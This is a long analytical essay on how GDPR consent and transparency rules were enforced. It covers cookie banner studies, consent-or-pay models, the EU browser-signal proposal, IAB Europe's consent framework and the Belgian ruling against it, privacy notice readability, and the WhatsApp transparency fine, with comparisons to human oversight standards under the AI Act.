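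In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million. Google's fine was for placing advertisements between emails in Gmail and for steering people creating an account towards cookies for personalised advertising. Google had not made clear to them that using the service required accepting advertising cookies of some kind. Shein's site set advertising cookies as soon as a visitor arrived, and set more after the visitor clicked "reject all". The Shein decision matters more for this comparison because the regulator punished the company for having a reject button that did not work, rather than for not having one.

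### What the regulators agreed on

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, had meanwhile sought a common interpretation of the law. In its May 2020 guidelines, it rejected scrolling as a form of consent and ruled out "cookie walls", which block people who refuse cookies. In September 2021 it set up a taskforce to coordinate the authorities' responses to noyb's complaints.

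The taskforce reported in January 2023 that the authorities agreed pre-ticked boxes were invalid. The vast majority also held that a banner with an "accept" button needs a way to refuse on the same page, but a few disagreed because the ePrivacy Directive does not mention a "reject" option. Dimova and colleagues read the Italian authority's guidance as discouraging an equal option to refuse. The taskforce declined to set a general standard for colour and contrast and left authorities to judge each banner separately.

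A month later the Board adopted the final version of its guidelines on deceptive design, which are formally about social media platforms. They sort deceptive designs into six types, including overloading people with requests and obstructing them when they try to change a setting. The guidelines give inspectors terms for these designs and many examples, but no measurable test that a banner can pass or fail.

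### Banners after enforcement

Dimova and colleagues made the longest measurement, using archived copies of European websites. Among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024, including banners with the "reject" option on a later page. Most of the growth came in two bursts. The first was during 2022, after the French fines and noyb's first complaints. The second began in December 2023, and the researchers have no firm explanation for it. The archives missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

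Live visits to popular websites give higher figures. In May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, ran a program from the United Kingdom that tried to visit 3,000 websites. It reached 2,061 and found a cookie notice on 1,058. A third of the notices had no direct way to refuse, and another 17% had one but made "accept" stand out. The remaining half had neither problem. British law has kept the GDPR's definition of consent, but many of the sites were global, and some may not be subject to it. The test covered only the buttons, so the share of lawful notices is probably lower than half.

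Website owners have also found designs that the rules do not clearly forbid. They still steer users towards accepting, mainly through design choices for which the taskforce declined to set a standard. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* examined screenshots of banners from 2,579 websites, taken in December 2024, and classed 45% of the relevant sites as fully compliant. According to a computer model that predicts which parts of an image attract attention, 38% of the compliant banners drew the eye towards accepting through the colour, size or position of the button. EU websites did this about 48% more often than others. *When the Abyss Looks Back*, based on visits between January and October 2025, reports that banners with only an "accept" button had disappeared from its sample, but that on 61% of EU banners refusing still took more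 clicks than accepting or was harder to see.

Clarke and Mehrnezhad also counted tracking requests before and after a visitor made a choice. A tracking request is a message from the visitor's browser to an address that appears on public lists of trackers and advertisers.

| Average per website | Before any choice | After accepting | After refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking requests (mean) | 43.4 | 218.5 | 44.5 |
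| Tracking requests (median) | 16 | 51 | 18 |
| Cookies (mean) | 12.7 | 50.6 | 12.8 |

Refusing avoids most of the tracking that follows acceptance, but it does not bring tracking down to zero, or even below its level at the start of the visit. On 62% of the 602 sites where the program managed to refuse, requests rose afterwards, though the medians suggest that the typical rise was small. Tracking before the visitor answers, shown in the first column, is the larger problem, because the typical site had already contacted trackers 16 times by then. Some of these requests may be lawful, because the United Kingdom has exempted certain analytics cookies from consent since February 2026.

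Other studies found that many websites set cookies that visitors had refused. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite a 2023 study of 97,000 websites in which 65.4% of those with a "reject" option still set analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. *When the Abyss Looks Back*, which used a much smaller test set, found that 58% of domains still set cookies from other companies. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) traces the problem to how online advertising works. Websites contact advertising companies as usual, attach a note that the visitor has refused, and rely on the recipients to discard the data.

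None of these studies repeats an earlier one's test, so they cannot show whether sites have become less likely to ignore refusals since 2019. The improvement in "reject" buttons is well documented, but nobody has a comparable series of measurements of what sites do after a user clicks one.

### Consent or pay

Websites that must let visitors refuse tracking can still charge them for refusing. Under this model, known as "consent or pay", visitors either accept tracking or buy a subscription. *When the Abyss Looks Back* reproduces a banner from the German television magazine Hörzu that let visitors choose between paying €4 and being profiled by 207 other companies. A banner from the Spanish newspaper El Confidencial set the price of refusing at €36.

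*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a thesis written well before it was posted online, predicted that many sites would respond to a lawful "do not track" signal with tracking walls (also called cookie walls). *Tracking Walls, Take-It-Or-Leave-It Choices, the GDPR, and the ePrivacy Regulation* (2025), another older work, concluded that the GDPR does not ban all such walls. The Court of Justice gave the paid version some support in July 2023, when it wrote in a case about Facebook's owner, Meta, that people who refuse consent must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Four months later, Meta began to offer Europeans Facebook and Instagram without advertising, from €9.99 a month.

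The European Data Protection Board said in April 2024 that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if users can only choose between tracking and paying. It advised platforms to consider adding a free option with advertising that uses less personal data or none. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act for offering the same choice. The Board's opinion does not cover ordinary newspapers, and most national authorities, including France's CNIL, accept a paywall as the alternative to tracking if the price is fair.

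Researchers disagree about the law too. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found "accept or pay" on 25 of their 1,058 notices and counted all of them as violations, while *Using Salient Object Detection* classes paywalls as likely compliant. "Accept or pay" is still rare on the web as a whole, so the disagreement hardly affects the overall figures. It matters more for the argument about open rules, because regulators made refusal easier to find and some publishers responded by charging for it, which required new interpretation.

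### The browser signal and the data omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a remedy for consent fatigue as part of the data omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and the cookie rules. Article 88a would have moved most of the cookie rules into the GDPR. Article 88b would have required websites to obey an automatic signal from the browser, so that people could state their choice once instead of on every site. The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* (2026) reports that websites would have had two years to accept such signals and browsers four years to provide them. News publishers could ignore a refusal sent by the browser and ask again on their own pages.

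Earlier attempts failed. In 2017 the Commission proposed a similar option in a regulation meant to replace the ePrivacy Directive, but abandoned it in February 2025. A voluntary "cookie pledge" for companies in 2023 found little support.

The case for the signal came mainly from noyb. It argued that browsers, which already send websites a user's preferred language, could just as easily send a refusal of tracking, as they do in California. According to noyb, only 3% to 10% of people want tracking, but up to 90% consent when shown manipulative banners. The 3% to 10% figure warrants caution because noyb cites no study for it, and in the German experiment by Utz and colleagues, more visitors accepted than declined when both buttons were equally prominent.

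Google argued against Article 88b in a lobbying paper. By noyb's hostile account, the company warned that online advertising would stop without banners and that quality media would suffer. The group replied that people could still consent to individual sites and purposes, and that the media were exempt. The Capitol Forum reports that publishers still feared readers used to refusing everywhere else would refuse them too. If Google's warning is right and advertising income would collapse once refusing took no effort, much of today's consent must come from people who accept because refusing is a nuisance.

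Other objections did not depend on Google's figures. Polish diplomats thought the signal would favour the largest technology companies, some of which make the browsers. Some critics doubted that one setting for the whole web could count as specific consent. EDRi (2026) considered it legitimate to make refusals last longer but wanted to keep the rules within the ePrivacy framework. One of its advisers also feared that the signal's technical standards would be late, citing the delayed standards for high-risk AI.

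The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed Article 88b from its draft of 18 June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying. In September, 19 organisations, businesses and academics, including noyb and EDRi, published an open letter asking for the article to be restored. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the signatories attacked the rest of the data omnibus and regarded Article 88b as its only simplification that would benefit the public.

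On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating mandate for the Digital Omnibus that deletes Articles 88a and 88b and keeps cookies under the ePrivacy Directive, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Websites would need no consent for six purposes, including their own anonymous visitor statistics, security, and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page's content. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, adds that users would have to be able to refuse with a single click. After a refusal, a site could not ask again for the same purpose for four months, compared with six in the Commission's proposal. Germany, which voted against the mandate with Austria and Estonia, considered three months enough, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

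None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to consider and plans to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only once it has done so. Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). After the negotiations, the Council's text would give member states 24 months to change their national laws, so visitors would notice little before 2029.

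The signal would have reduced steering and consent fatigue, but websites could still have ignored it. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of American websites, found that advertisers still set cookies after people opted out.

### Why some faults lasted longer than others

In 2018 vendors and the advertising industry largely decided what the GDPR's consent rules required in practice, but by 2023 courts and regulators had taken over part of that role. They changed banners most when they named a specific feature that a website owner could add or remove. Owners still had the same incentive to obtain consent, so they turned from leaving out buttons to adjusting colours, placement and prices, as Edelman's theory would predict. But unlike the American judges who had accepted employers' policies as proof of compliance, regulators rejected several of the industry's first attempts, and the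 banners changed.

That correction depended on outsiders who could see the fault. When banners lacked buttons, a small group in Vienna could see this and threaten hundreds of companies at once. The CNIL inspected the technical behaviour of Shein's site, which few authorities do often, and found that it ignored refusals.

Failures of the oversight duty can be visible or hidden. A missing stop button is visible, like a missing "reject" button on a cookie banner. An overseer who approves every output is harder to detect, and is closer to software that ignores a user's refusal, because the control exists but has no effect. Even for the visible failure, three years and seven months passed between the start of the GDPR and the French fines that led other websites to change their banners. The same interval from 2 December 2027 would end in July 2031.

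## The advertising industry's shared consent framework

Many cookie banners store a visitor's answer in a format that the advertising industry wrote. The format is part of the Transparency and Consent Framework, a set of policies, technical specifications and contracts that IAB Europe, a Brussels trade association, manages for website owners, consent management platforms and advertising companies. The framework is the GDPR's clearest case of a regulated industry writing the technical standard for its own legal duty, and a regulator and two courts have ruled on it.

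The industry needed a common format because of real-time bidding, in which software auctions the advertising space on a page while the page loads. According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 21/2022 of 2 February 2022* (2022), thousands of companies receive information about visitors through these auctions, which sell billions of advertisements a day. Most of these companies never deal with the visitor, so if they rely on consent, the website has to ask for it on their behalf and pass on the answer in a form their computers can read.

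### How consent travels through an auction

IAB Europe keeps a Global Vendor List, a file that gives each registered advertising company a number. Google is number 755, according to its *Transparency and Consent Framework v2.0 Policies*, and is also consent platform number 300. Veale, Nouwens and Teixeira Santos (2022), in *Impossible Asks*, counted 790 companies on the list in February 2022. Participation cost €1,200 a year.

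Companies on the list must choose their purposes from a fixed set written by IAB Europe, such as "measure content performance" and "apply market research to generate audience insights". The uniform wording lets software process every answer in the same way, but visitors read the same sentence about companies that do quite different things with their data.

Suppose someone opens a newspaper's website for the first time:

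1. The newspaper's consent platform shows a banner with the purposes and the companies.
2. The visitor answers. The platform encodes the answer as a line of characters, the consent string, and stores it in the browser in a cookie named "euconsent-v2".
3. A "sell-side platform", which sells advertising space for the newspaper, sends out a bid request. The request describes the page and the visitor, and the consent string is attached to it.
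4. An "ad exchange" passes the request to "demand-side platforms", which bid for advertisers. They may add information from data brokers, who compile profiles from browsing, purchases and other sources.
5. Each company that receives the request should read the string and use the data only as the visitor allowed.
6. The winning bidder's advertisement appears on the page.

The string contains no name or identifying number. But the consent platform sees the visitor's IP address when it creates the string, and bidders receive the string together with other data about the same person. A refusal produces a string too, so even people who want to share nothing have that preference sent to many companies.

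The fifth step depends on trust, and the participants disagreed about who was responsible for it. According to Veale and colleagues, advertising companies relied on the records they received, consent platforms said they only supplied a configurable tool, and website owners said they followed rules made by others. IAB Europe denied responsibility for data it did not hold.

Only registered members who accept IAB Europe's terms can use the framework, whereas anyone can build a website with the web's basic standards without asking permission. Veale and colleagues call the framework a mixture of "code, club and contract". IAB Europe's (2025) policies, issued in January, still forbid participants to modify their implementation unless the rules expressly allow it.

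### What IAB Europe checked

IAB Europe validated each consent platform's software once, in advance. The Brussels Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that this prevented the software from generating unreadable or wrongly formatted strings. But nobody validated individual strings, so a platform could pass the test and later record consent that no visitor had given. IAB Europe's policies prohibited falsification but contained no other provision on it. Matte and colleagues had already found banners that stored consent before anyone clicked.

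In August 2021 IAB Europe announced a compliance programme for advertising companies, based on checks of live websites. The Belgian regulator considered it plainly insufficient. Veale and colleagues point out that such checks show only what passes through the browser, while most of the ad auction takes place between companies' servers. They also cite a January 2022 report of an advertising company caught tampering with consent signals.

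IAB Europe could suspend a participant that broke the rules, a serious penalty for a company that depends on the auctions. But IAB Europe's yearly turnover was only about €2.5 million, and many of the companies it would have to audit were its own members. Its board included representatives of Google and Microsoft. A strict audit could have ended these companies' access to European advertising, so Veale and colleagues had good reason to doubt IAB Europe's independence.

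### The Belgian decision of February 2022

In 2019 the Belgian authority received four complaints about the framework directly and five through authorities in other EU countries. It combined them into one case, which it led because IAB Europe has its only registered office in Belgium. Other authorities raised two objections to its draft decision. After it dealt with these, all the authorities concerned approved the decision, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022).

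The case depended on whether IAB Europe was a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed. Most of the law's duties fall on controllers. The regulator held that IAB Europe was one, jointly with the websites, consent platforms and advertising companies, although it had little of the data itself. It found three main failures:

- **Legal basis.** IAB Europe had no legal ground for processing the string. The companies could not rely on consent collected through the framework either, because the purposes were vague and there were too many recipients for anyone to make an informed choice. Nor could they rely on their "legitimate interests", since these did not outweigh the interests of the people concerned.
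- **Information.** The standard texts were too general for visitors to understand what would happen to their data.
- **Security.** Companies received a consent signal without any safeguard that it was genuine, and a consent platform could forge one.

IAB Europe also had no data protection officer, no impact assessment and no adequate register of its processing, because it did not think these duties applied to it. Waldman describes measures of this kind as symbols of compliance.

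The regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000, about a tenth of its yearly turnover. It also ordered IAB Europe to prohibit the use of legitimate interests, prevent consent boxes from being ticked by default, vet participants strictly and protect the integrity of the string. IAB Europe had two months to submit a plan and, once the regulator approved it, six months to carry it out. IAB Europe (2022) responded, correctly, that the decision did not make consent pop-ups illegal as such. It appealed on 4 March 2022.

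### What the courts upheld

The appeal went to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal. In September 2022 the court criticised the regulator for adopting some of the complainants' allegations without investigating them properly, and referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The regulator nevertheless approved IAB Europe's action plan in January 2023, but suspended the plan in March after both IAB Europe and the complainants had appealed against the approval.

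The Court of Justice held in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (7 March 2024) that a consent string is personal data if someone can link it, by reasonable means, to an identifier such as an IP address, even if IAB Europe needs its members' help to make the link. The Court also held that an industry body can be a joint controller if it gives its members binding rules on how to record and share consent, and so influences the processing for its own purposes. This responsibility does not automatically extend to what the members do with the data afterwards. The Court left the Belgian court to apply these rules to the facts.

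The Market Court gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025, eleven days short of seven years after the GDPR began to apply.

| The regulator's position in 2022 | The Market Court's ruling in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The consent string is personal data | Annulled for poor reasoning, but the court reached the same conclusion |
| The Belgian authority may lead the case | Annulled for poor reasoning, but the court supplied the missing reasons |
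| IAB Europe is jointly responsible for the string | Upheld |
| IAB Europe is jointly responsible for later processing in the auctions | Rejected |
| IAB Europe broke the rules on legal basis, information and security | Upheld for processing within the framework |
| IAB Europe must pay €250,000 | Upheld |

Both sides claimed success. IAB Europe (2025) announced that the court had annulled the decision and confirmed the organisation's "limited role". The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, replied in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court had annulled only three points and had itself corrected two of them. The regulator, the Belgian Data Protection Authority, wrote in *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) that the decision was annulled on procedural grounds. Whether the decision is described as annulled matters little in practice,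 because the court used its full powers to find the infringements again and confirm the penalty.

The court rejected IAB Europe's argument that it merely offered the industry a standard, because participants must process data as the framework prescribes and IAB Europe can enforce this. The judges also expected IAB Europe to produce evidence that its security safeguards worked, and it had not done so.

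The court's reasoning on legal basis dealt mainly with IAB Europe's processing of the string. The court found, for instance, that IAB Europe had never asked anyone for consent to create the string. It did not examine in the same detail whether an advertiser could lawfully rely on a visitor's "accept".

### The framework after the ruling

The judgment concerned version 2.0, which IAB Europe had replaced with version 2.2 in May 2023. Some of the changes in version 2.2 came from the action plan. In May 2025, IAB Europe said that it could quickly make the changes needed to reflect its joint responsibility, and that the plan, which was still suspended, already contained them.

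Two more versions have followed. Google's *Publisher integration with the IAB Europe TCF* told website owners to adopt version 2.3 by 1 March 2026. This version requires the string to include a section on "disclosed vendors", according to Cookie Confirm's *Microsoft TCF v2.3 update*. Version 2.4 appeared on 23 July 2026. Cookiebot's *IAB Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF v2.4)* says this version gives visitors clearer information about companies' "features", which visitors cannot switch on or off individually. The new version also makes it easier for a website to apply a logged-in user's choice on several devices. Consent platforms had to add the new information to websites by 23 October 2026, and have until 23 February 2027 to add it to mobile apps and internet-connected televisions.

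These revisions show that IAB Europe can change a standard across the industry within months. But the latest two, as described by the companies that implement them, mostly add information. Neither description includes a check that an individual string matches what the visitor chose.

### Could any version make the auctions lawful?

A week after the Belgian decision, Veale and colleagues argued that no revision of the framework could make real-time bidding comply with the decision unless the auctions changed fundamentally. The regulator had also written that it was uncertain whether the framework could be reconciled with the GDPR.

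Their main argument concerns informed consent. A website cannot tell visitors in advance what data will be combined, because companies decide this during the auction for the ad space. It also does not know which companies will want to bid, so it has to ask for consent to all of them. On the British websites surveyed by Nouwens and colleagues, the median number of companies was 315. The regulator wanted more specific information about each company, which would make an already unreadable text longer. Asking about only a few companies would end the open market the framework was built to support.

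Withdrawing consent is also difficult. Visitors would need to remember which websites they had visited and find each banner again. By then, a company might have left the vendor list, which had changed 129 times in about two and a half years. If IAB Europe expelled a company for misconduct, visitors could no longer use the banner to withdraw consent from it. Notifying every company that already had the data would require companies to match the visitor's identity across their systems, which is the tracking the visitor wanted to stop.

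The remaining difficulties concern people's rights over their data and the security of the string. Advertising companies can recognise a browser well enough to target it but often cannot send its owner a copy of the data. Veale and colleagues concede that this problem may have a technical solution. They are more pessimistic about security, because servers exchange the data without going through IAB Europe, and one forged string can quickly spread to many companies.

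The article is a legal and technical analysis and did not test alternative designs. Veale disclosed having been party to a related complaint in the United Kingdom. The article defended the regulator's broad view of IAB Europe's responsibility as consistent with an earlier ruling on Facebook's "like" button, but the Court of Justice later relied on that same ruling to define the responsibility more narrowly.

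IAB Europe relied on the narrower line in its reply to the regulator. Its *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) argues that the findings about advertisers' legal grounds, and the resulting sanctions, wrongly assumed that IAB Europe was responsible for the later processing. It adds that version 2.2 of the framework had already addressed several regulators' concerns, including the use of legitimate interests to personalise advertising. AdExchanger's *RTB RIP* reports that IAB Europe's chief executive, Townsend Feehan, maintained that the auctions could comply if the industry found a way to respect people's consent.

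The reply is stronger on IAB Europe's liability than on the lawfulness of the auctions. If visitors cannot give informed consent to hundreds of companies, the consent is invalid whoever is responsible for it. Restricting the use of legitimate interests does not solve this problem and makes the companies more dependent on consent. The Market Court did not settle the question, but Veale and colleagues have the better argument on informed consent, because the difficulty comes from the number of bidders and the unpredictability of the auction, and new wording cannot change either.

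### What a legal presumption would have changed

Following the framework gave companies no legal protection, so a regulator could find that a company had followed every rule and still broken the law. Even after the Belgian decision, IAB Europe hoped to turn the framework into an approved code of conduct under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity would put the burden of proof on the authority. The Belgian case took about six years from the complaints to the final judgment, even though the authority faced no such presumption.

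The Commission reviews harmonised standards, a safeguard that IAB Europe's framework lacked because IAB Europe could put it into use without a regulator's approval. A careful reviewer could have noticed the vague purposes and the unlimited list of recipients before they appeared on millions of screens.

Forged consent would have been harder to catch in such a review, because the policies already prohibited it. IAB Europe's mistake was to test the software's output for correct form without checking whether it was true. An oversight standard could repeat this by requiring a log of every human decision without requiring evidence that overseers notice errors.

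Prior assessment should produce a better text than the one the advertising industry wrote for itself, but the presumption would make any fault the assessment missed harder to correct. The second effect probably matters more for human oversight, because the most likely faults appear only when people use the system. If a bank's reviewers approved everything, the bank could not rely on the presumption, but the provider could, even if its interface had encouraged them to do so.

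Authorities would also be unable to correct a weak oversight standard by fining the body that wrote it, as the Belgian regulator fined IAB Europe over the consent framework. They would have to challenge the standard itself or proceed against providers one by one. IAB Europe was a joint controller because it ran the framework, decided who could join and enforced the rules. Veale and colleagues distinguish it from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which publish voluntary documents and leave others to apply them. CEN and CENELEC, which are drafting the AI Act's standards, are much closer to that model. IAB Europe warned that a broad idea of responsibility would discourage organisations from writing standards, but the warning is less convincing for them.

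## Privacy notices and compliance audits

Most cookie banners link to a privacy notice, also called a privacy policy, where the website's owner gives the information that Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require. Companies and their lawyers wrote these notices without a shared industry format comparable to IAB Europe's consent framework. Each notice had to cover every item those articles list and still be "concise" and in "clear and plain language". Studies of notices from before and after May 2018 suggest that companies improved coverage much more than clarity.

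### Longer notices that were no easier to read

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared earlier and later versions of 6,278 English-language policies. Almost half came from websites popular in EU countries, and the rest from a worldwide selection.

| Average per policy | EU, before | EU, after | Worldwide, before | Worldwide, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
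| Words | 1,936 | 2,621 | 1,709 | 2,140 |
| Sentences | 53 | 71 | 48 | 59 |
| Words per sentence | 53 | 50 | 42 | 44 |

The EU notices grew by 35%, but their sentences stayed about as long as before. Some of the extra text was useful. Linden and colleagues used software to label each passage by topic, and found that coverage of how long a company keeps data improved by 52%, while coverage of people's options to see, correct or delete their data improved by 21%. Nearly as many EU notices became less specific about the company's practices (22.7%) as became more specific (25.2%). Some companies covered more practices but in vaguer terms.

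The notices' appearance improved slightly. Linden and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people, and the share of ratings of EU notices as attractive rose from 47.7% to 51.1%. But they asked participants not to read the text, so the result doesn't measure whether anyone understood it.

Privacy notices were already getting longer before the GDPR. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) covers more than a million English-language policies from over 130,000 websites. Their median length rose from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019, with a sharper increase after the GDPR. The median reading level rose from American school grade 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, so a typical policy now requires some university education to understand.

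Because of this earlier trend, a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the law's effect. Amos and colleagues therefore compared policies from early 2018 that contained phrases associated with the GDPR with those that did not. The first group had grown by an average of 136 lines since the previous version, and the second by 15. Companies that mention the GDPR may also have more to disclose, but the difference is large enough that the law probably caused much of the growth.

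Longer privacy notices still left out some tracking practices. Amos and colleagues cite a measurement showing that 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular websites used web beacons, tiny images that notify another company when someone visits a page. Only 25.8% of privacy policies in 2019 mentioned them. The two figures cover different groups of websites, so the true gap between use and disclosure may be smaller.

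The largest study of readability under the GDPR covers Germany. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, examined 585,329 policies from 75,683 German firms between 2014 and 2021. They report that the law doubled or tripled the average length. To measure readability they used the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score:

score = 180 − (average words per sentence) − 58.5 × (average syllables per word)

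A higher readability score means easier text, and anything below 50 counts as difficult. Before the GDPR, privacy notices scored 36.44 on average. A notice with 20 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 37. The average fell by 3% to 4% after the GDPR took effect. The German text of the GDPR itself scores 8.83.

That fall is small and depends on the formula used. Gambato and colleagues tried 33 readability measures, of which 22 worsened and seven improved. These formulas also can't detect a vague promise written in short words. The plain-language duty probably did not make the average notice easier to read. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022), which covers 25 years of website policies, found that readability fell particularly when new privacy laws arrived. More recent work has not reported an improvement. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for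 Large Language Models* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies, describes readability and vagueness as continuing problems.

### Why companies disclosed more but did not write more clearly

*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, an earlier paper by the same German team (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), offers an explanation. It models a firm that can comply with a disclosure rule, a readability rule, both or neither, and a regulator that chooses which rules to check. The regulator can recognise a missing disclosure more reliably than an unreadable text, and if it has little money it can check only one rule.

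Suppose, using invented numbers, that a notice is worth 100 to a firm, each rule costs 20 to follow, and a firm caught breaking either rule gets nothing. A firm that has followed one rule has 80 left to lose, so following the second is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is at least 25% (20 out of 80). If inspectors detect a missing disclosure nine times out of ten, the regulator needs to check about 28% of notices for disclosures. If they detect unreadable text only six times out of ten, it needs to check about 42% for readability.

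The data broadly fit the model. German firms increased disclosure by 50% to 80%, depending on the measure, while readability changed far less, falling on one score and rising on another. In states with better-funded regulators, firms did not disclose more, but the readability of their privacy notices declined less. Average readability still fell in all 16 states.

This is an economic explanation for the pattern Edelman described in American workplaces, and it does not require firms to intend to mislead anyone. It also supports Bamberger and Mulligan's view that outside pressure can improve performance under a vague rule.

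### The WhatsApp case

The best-known test of the transparency duty concerned WhatsApp. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, opened an inquiry on 10 December 2018 and sent a draft decision to its counterparts two years later, according to its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. Eight authorities objected. The draft had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settled the dispute and told the Irish regulator to increase it, according to A&L Goodbody's *WhatsApp inquiry considers scope of transparency obligations under the GDPR*. In September 2021 the regulator announced a fine of €225 million.

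The regulator had examined only what WhatsApp told people, not whether the company could lawfully share data with the rest of Facebook. To learn about that sharing, readers had to follow links between several documents, which the regulator called a "needlessly frustrating exercise", according to The Journal's *'Patent ambiguity': WhatsApp's record €225 million fine underlines grave transparency issues* (2021). WhatsApp also listed several legal grounds for the same use of data and said the choice depended on the circumstances. The regulator was surprised that the company considered "patent ambiguity to represent transparency".

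WhatsApp had given no information to people who did not use the app. When a user switched on its contact feature, WhatsApp obtained the phone numbers of everyone in the user's address book. WhatsApp had not explained that if one of these people later joined, users who had their number would see the new account.

The lawyer Ruth Boardman sets out what the regulator wanted instead. According to Boardman, in *Irish Data Protection Commission WhatsApp decision*, a notice has to:

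- connect each purpose and legal ground to particular kinds of data and particular operations;
- name the law in question when the company relies on a legal obligation;
- explain which kinds of data go to which recipients, and why;
- give meaningful criteria for how long the company keeps data after someone closes an account.

WhatsApp objected that its notice was as detailed as those of comparable companies. The Irish regulator replied that an industry could not set its own level of compliance, and so refused the kind of deference that Edelman had found among American judges. But Boardman, whose firm advises companies on privacy, points out that the standard went well beyond normal practice. Neither the EDPB's website notice nor the Irish regulator's met that standard.

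WhatsApp published a new privacy notice in November 2021. It applied only in Europe and the United Kingdom, and was better organised and more detailed on several subjects, according to TechRadar's *WhatsApp is changing its European privacy policy after record fine*. WhatsApp notified users but did not require them to do anything (Bateman, 2021, *WhatsApp rewrites its Europe privacy policy*). The company said the update "does not change how we process, use or share user data", according to the IAPP's *WhatsApp revises privacy notice in Europe* (2021). Almost three years of investigation had therefore produced a fuller description of the same practices. A transparency duty cannot be expected to do much more by itself, and the description helps only people who read it.

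WhatsApp appealed in Ireland and also challenged the EDPB's decision before the EU's General Court, which dismissed the challenge in December 2022. The company appealed that dismissal in February 2023, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. According to the press release *GDPR* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 10 February 2026, more than seven years after the inquiry began, that WhatsApp could bring the challenge, and sent it back to the General Court for a decision on the merits. The ruling concerned the EDPB decision that had raised the fine, though The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) presents it as a right to contest the fine itself.

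### Complete or concise

The Irish regulator wanted more detail from WhatsApp, but it also criticised the company for writing a lot of text that communicated very little. A company can in principle meet both demands by replacing vague sentences with precise ones, but the amount of detail required grows quickly. A company that uses ten kinds of data for six purposes has up to 60 combinations to explain, each with its own legal ground and recipients.

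In later decisions on Meta, the regulator suggested tables as one solution. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, quotes the regulator's view that "the importance of concision" could not be overstated. A table can fit 60 combinations on a page or two and lets readers look up the one that applies to them. Another common solution is a short summary with links to the full text, but the WhatsApp decision makes this riskier. Boardman reads the decision as allowing linked documents only if people can easily tell when they have seen everything, for example because the company also offers a single combined version.

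The demand for completeness made privacy notices longer on average, although some of the added text was unnecessary. A good table would have limited the growth, but companies had little reason to make one while inspectors were mostly looking for missing items.

The WhatsApp standard may not have spread far. The law firm Fieldfisher thought a broader shift might not speed up without more enforcement, because a company must investigate and record its own use of data before it can write such a notice. Regulators are now looking more widely, and the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced in March that 25 authorities would check compliance with the transparency articles during the year.

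### The records behind the notice

Most GDPR paperwork is never published. Article 5(2), the "accountability" principle, requires organisations to be able to show that they follow the law's basic rules. Regulators can ask for the evidence at any time and carry out audits.

Suppose a shop hires an outside service to send its newsletter. It will typically create or update four kinds of document:

- **A record of processing.** Article 30 requires an entry with the purpose, the kinds of people and data, the recipients and, where possible, the date of deletion. Smaller organisations have a partial exemption.
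- **A vendor file.** Article 28 allows the shop to hire only services that offer "sufficient guarantees", so many companies send suppliers a checklist of questions. The contract must also give the shop a right to audit the service.
- **An impact assessment.** Article 35 requires one if the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. A plain newsletter will rarely need it, but detailed profiling of customers might. The assessment must describe the processing, weigh its necessity, identify the risks and set out measures against them.
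- **A consent log.** The shop keeps evidence of each sign-up.

An auditor can review all four documents in an afternoon and find that nothing is missing. To learn whether the newsletter service respects people's choices, the auditor would have to sign up, unsubscribe and see whether the messages stop. This test takes longer and needs someone who understands the software, so reviewing documents is the obvious shortcut.

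Compliance documents can still be useful. Whoever fills in a record of data processing has to ask, for example, what a newsletter service does with subscribers' addresses, and may learn that it keeps them forever. The benefit depends on whether that person can get an answer from the engineers and change how the addresses are handled.

### Waldman's interviews

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman found that privacy officers' ambitions seldom reached product teams. Many of the engineers Waldman interviewed had a narrow idea of privacy and thought mainly of notices or security measures such as encryption. Waldman also interviewed lawyers at outside firms, who drafted notices for clients and had limited contact with the people who built the products.

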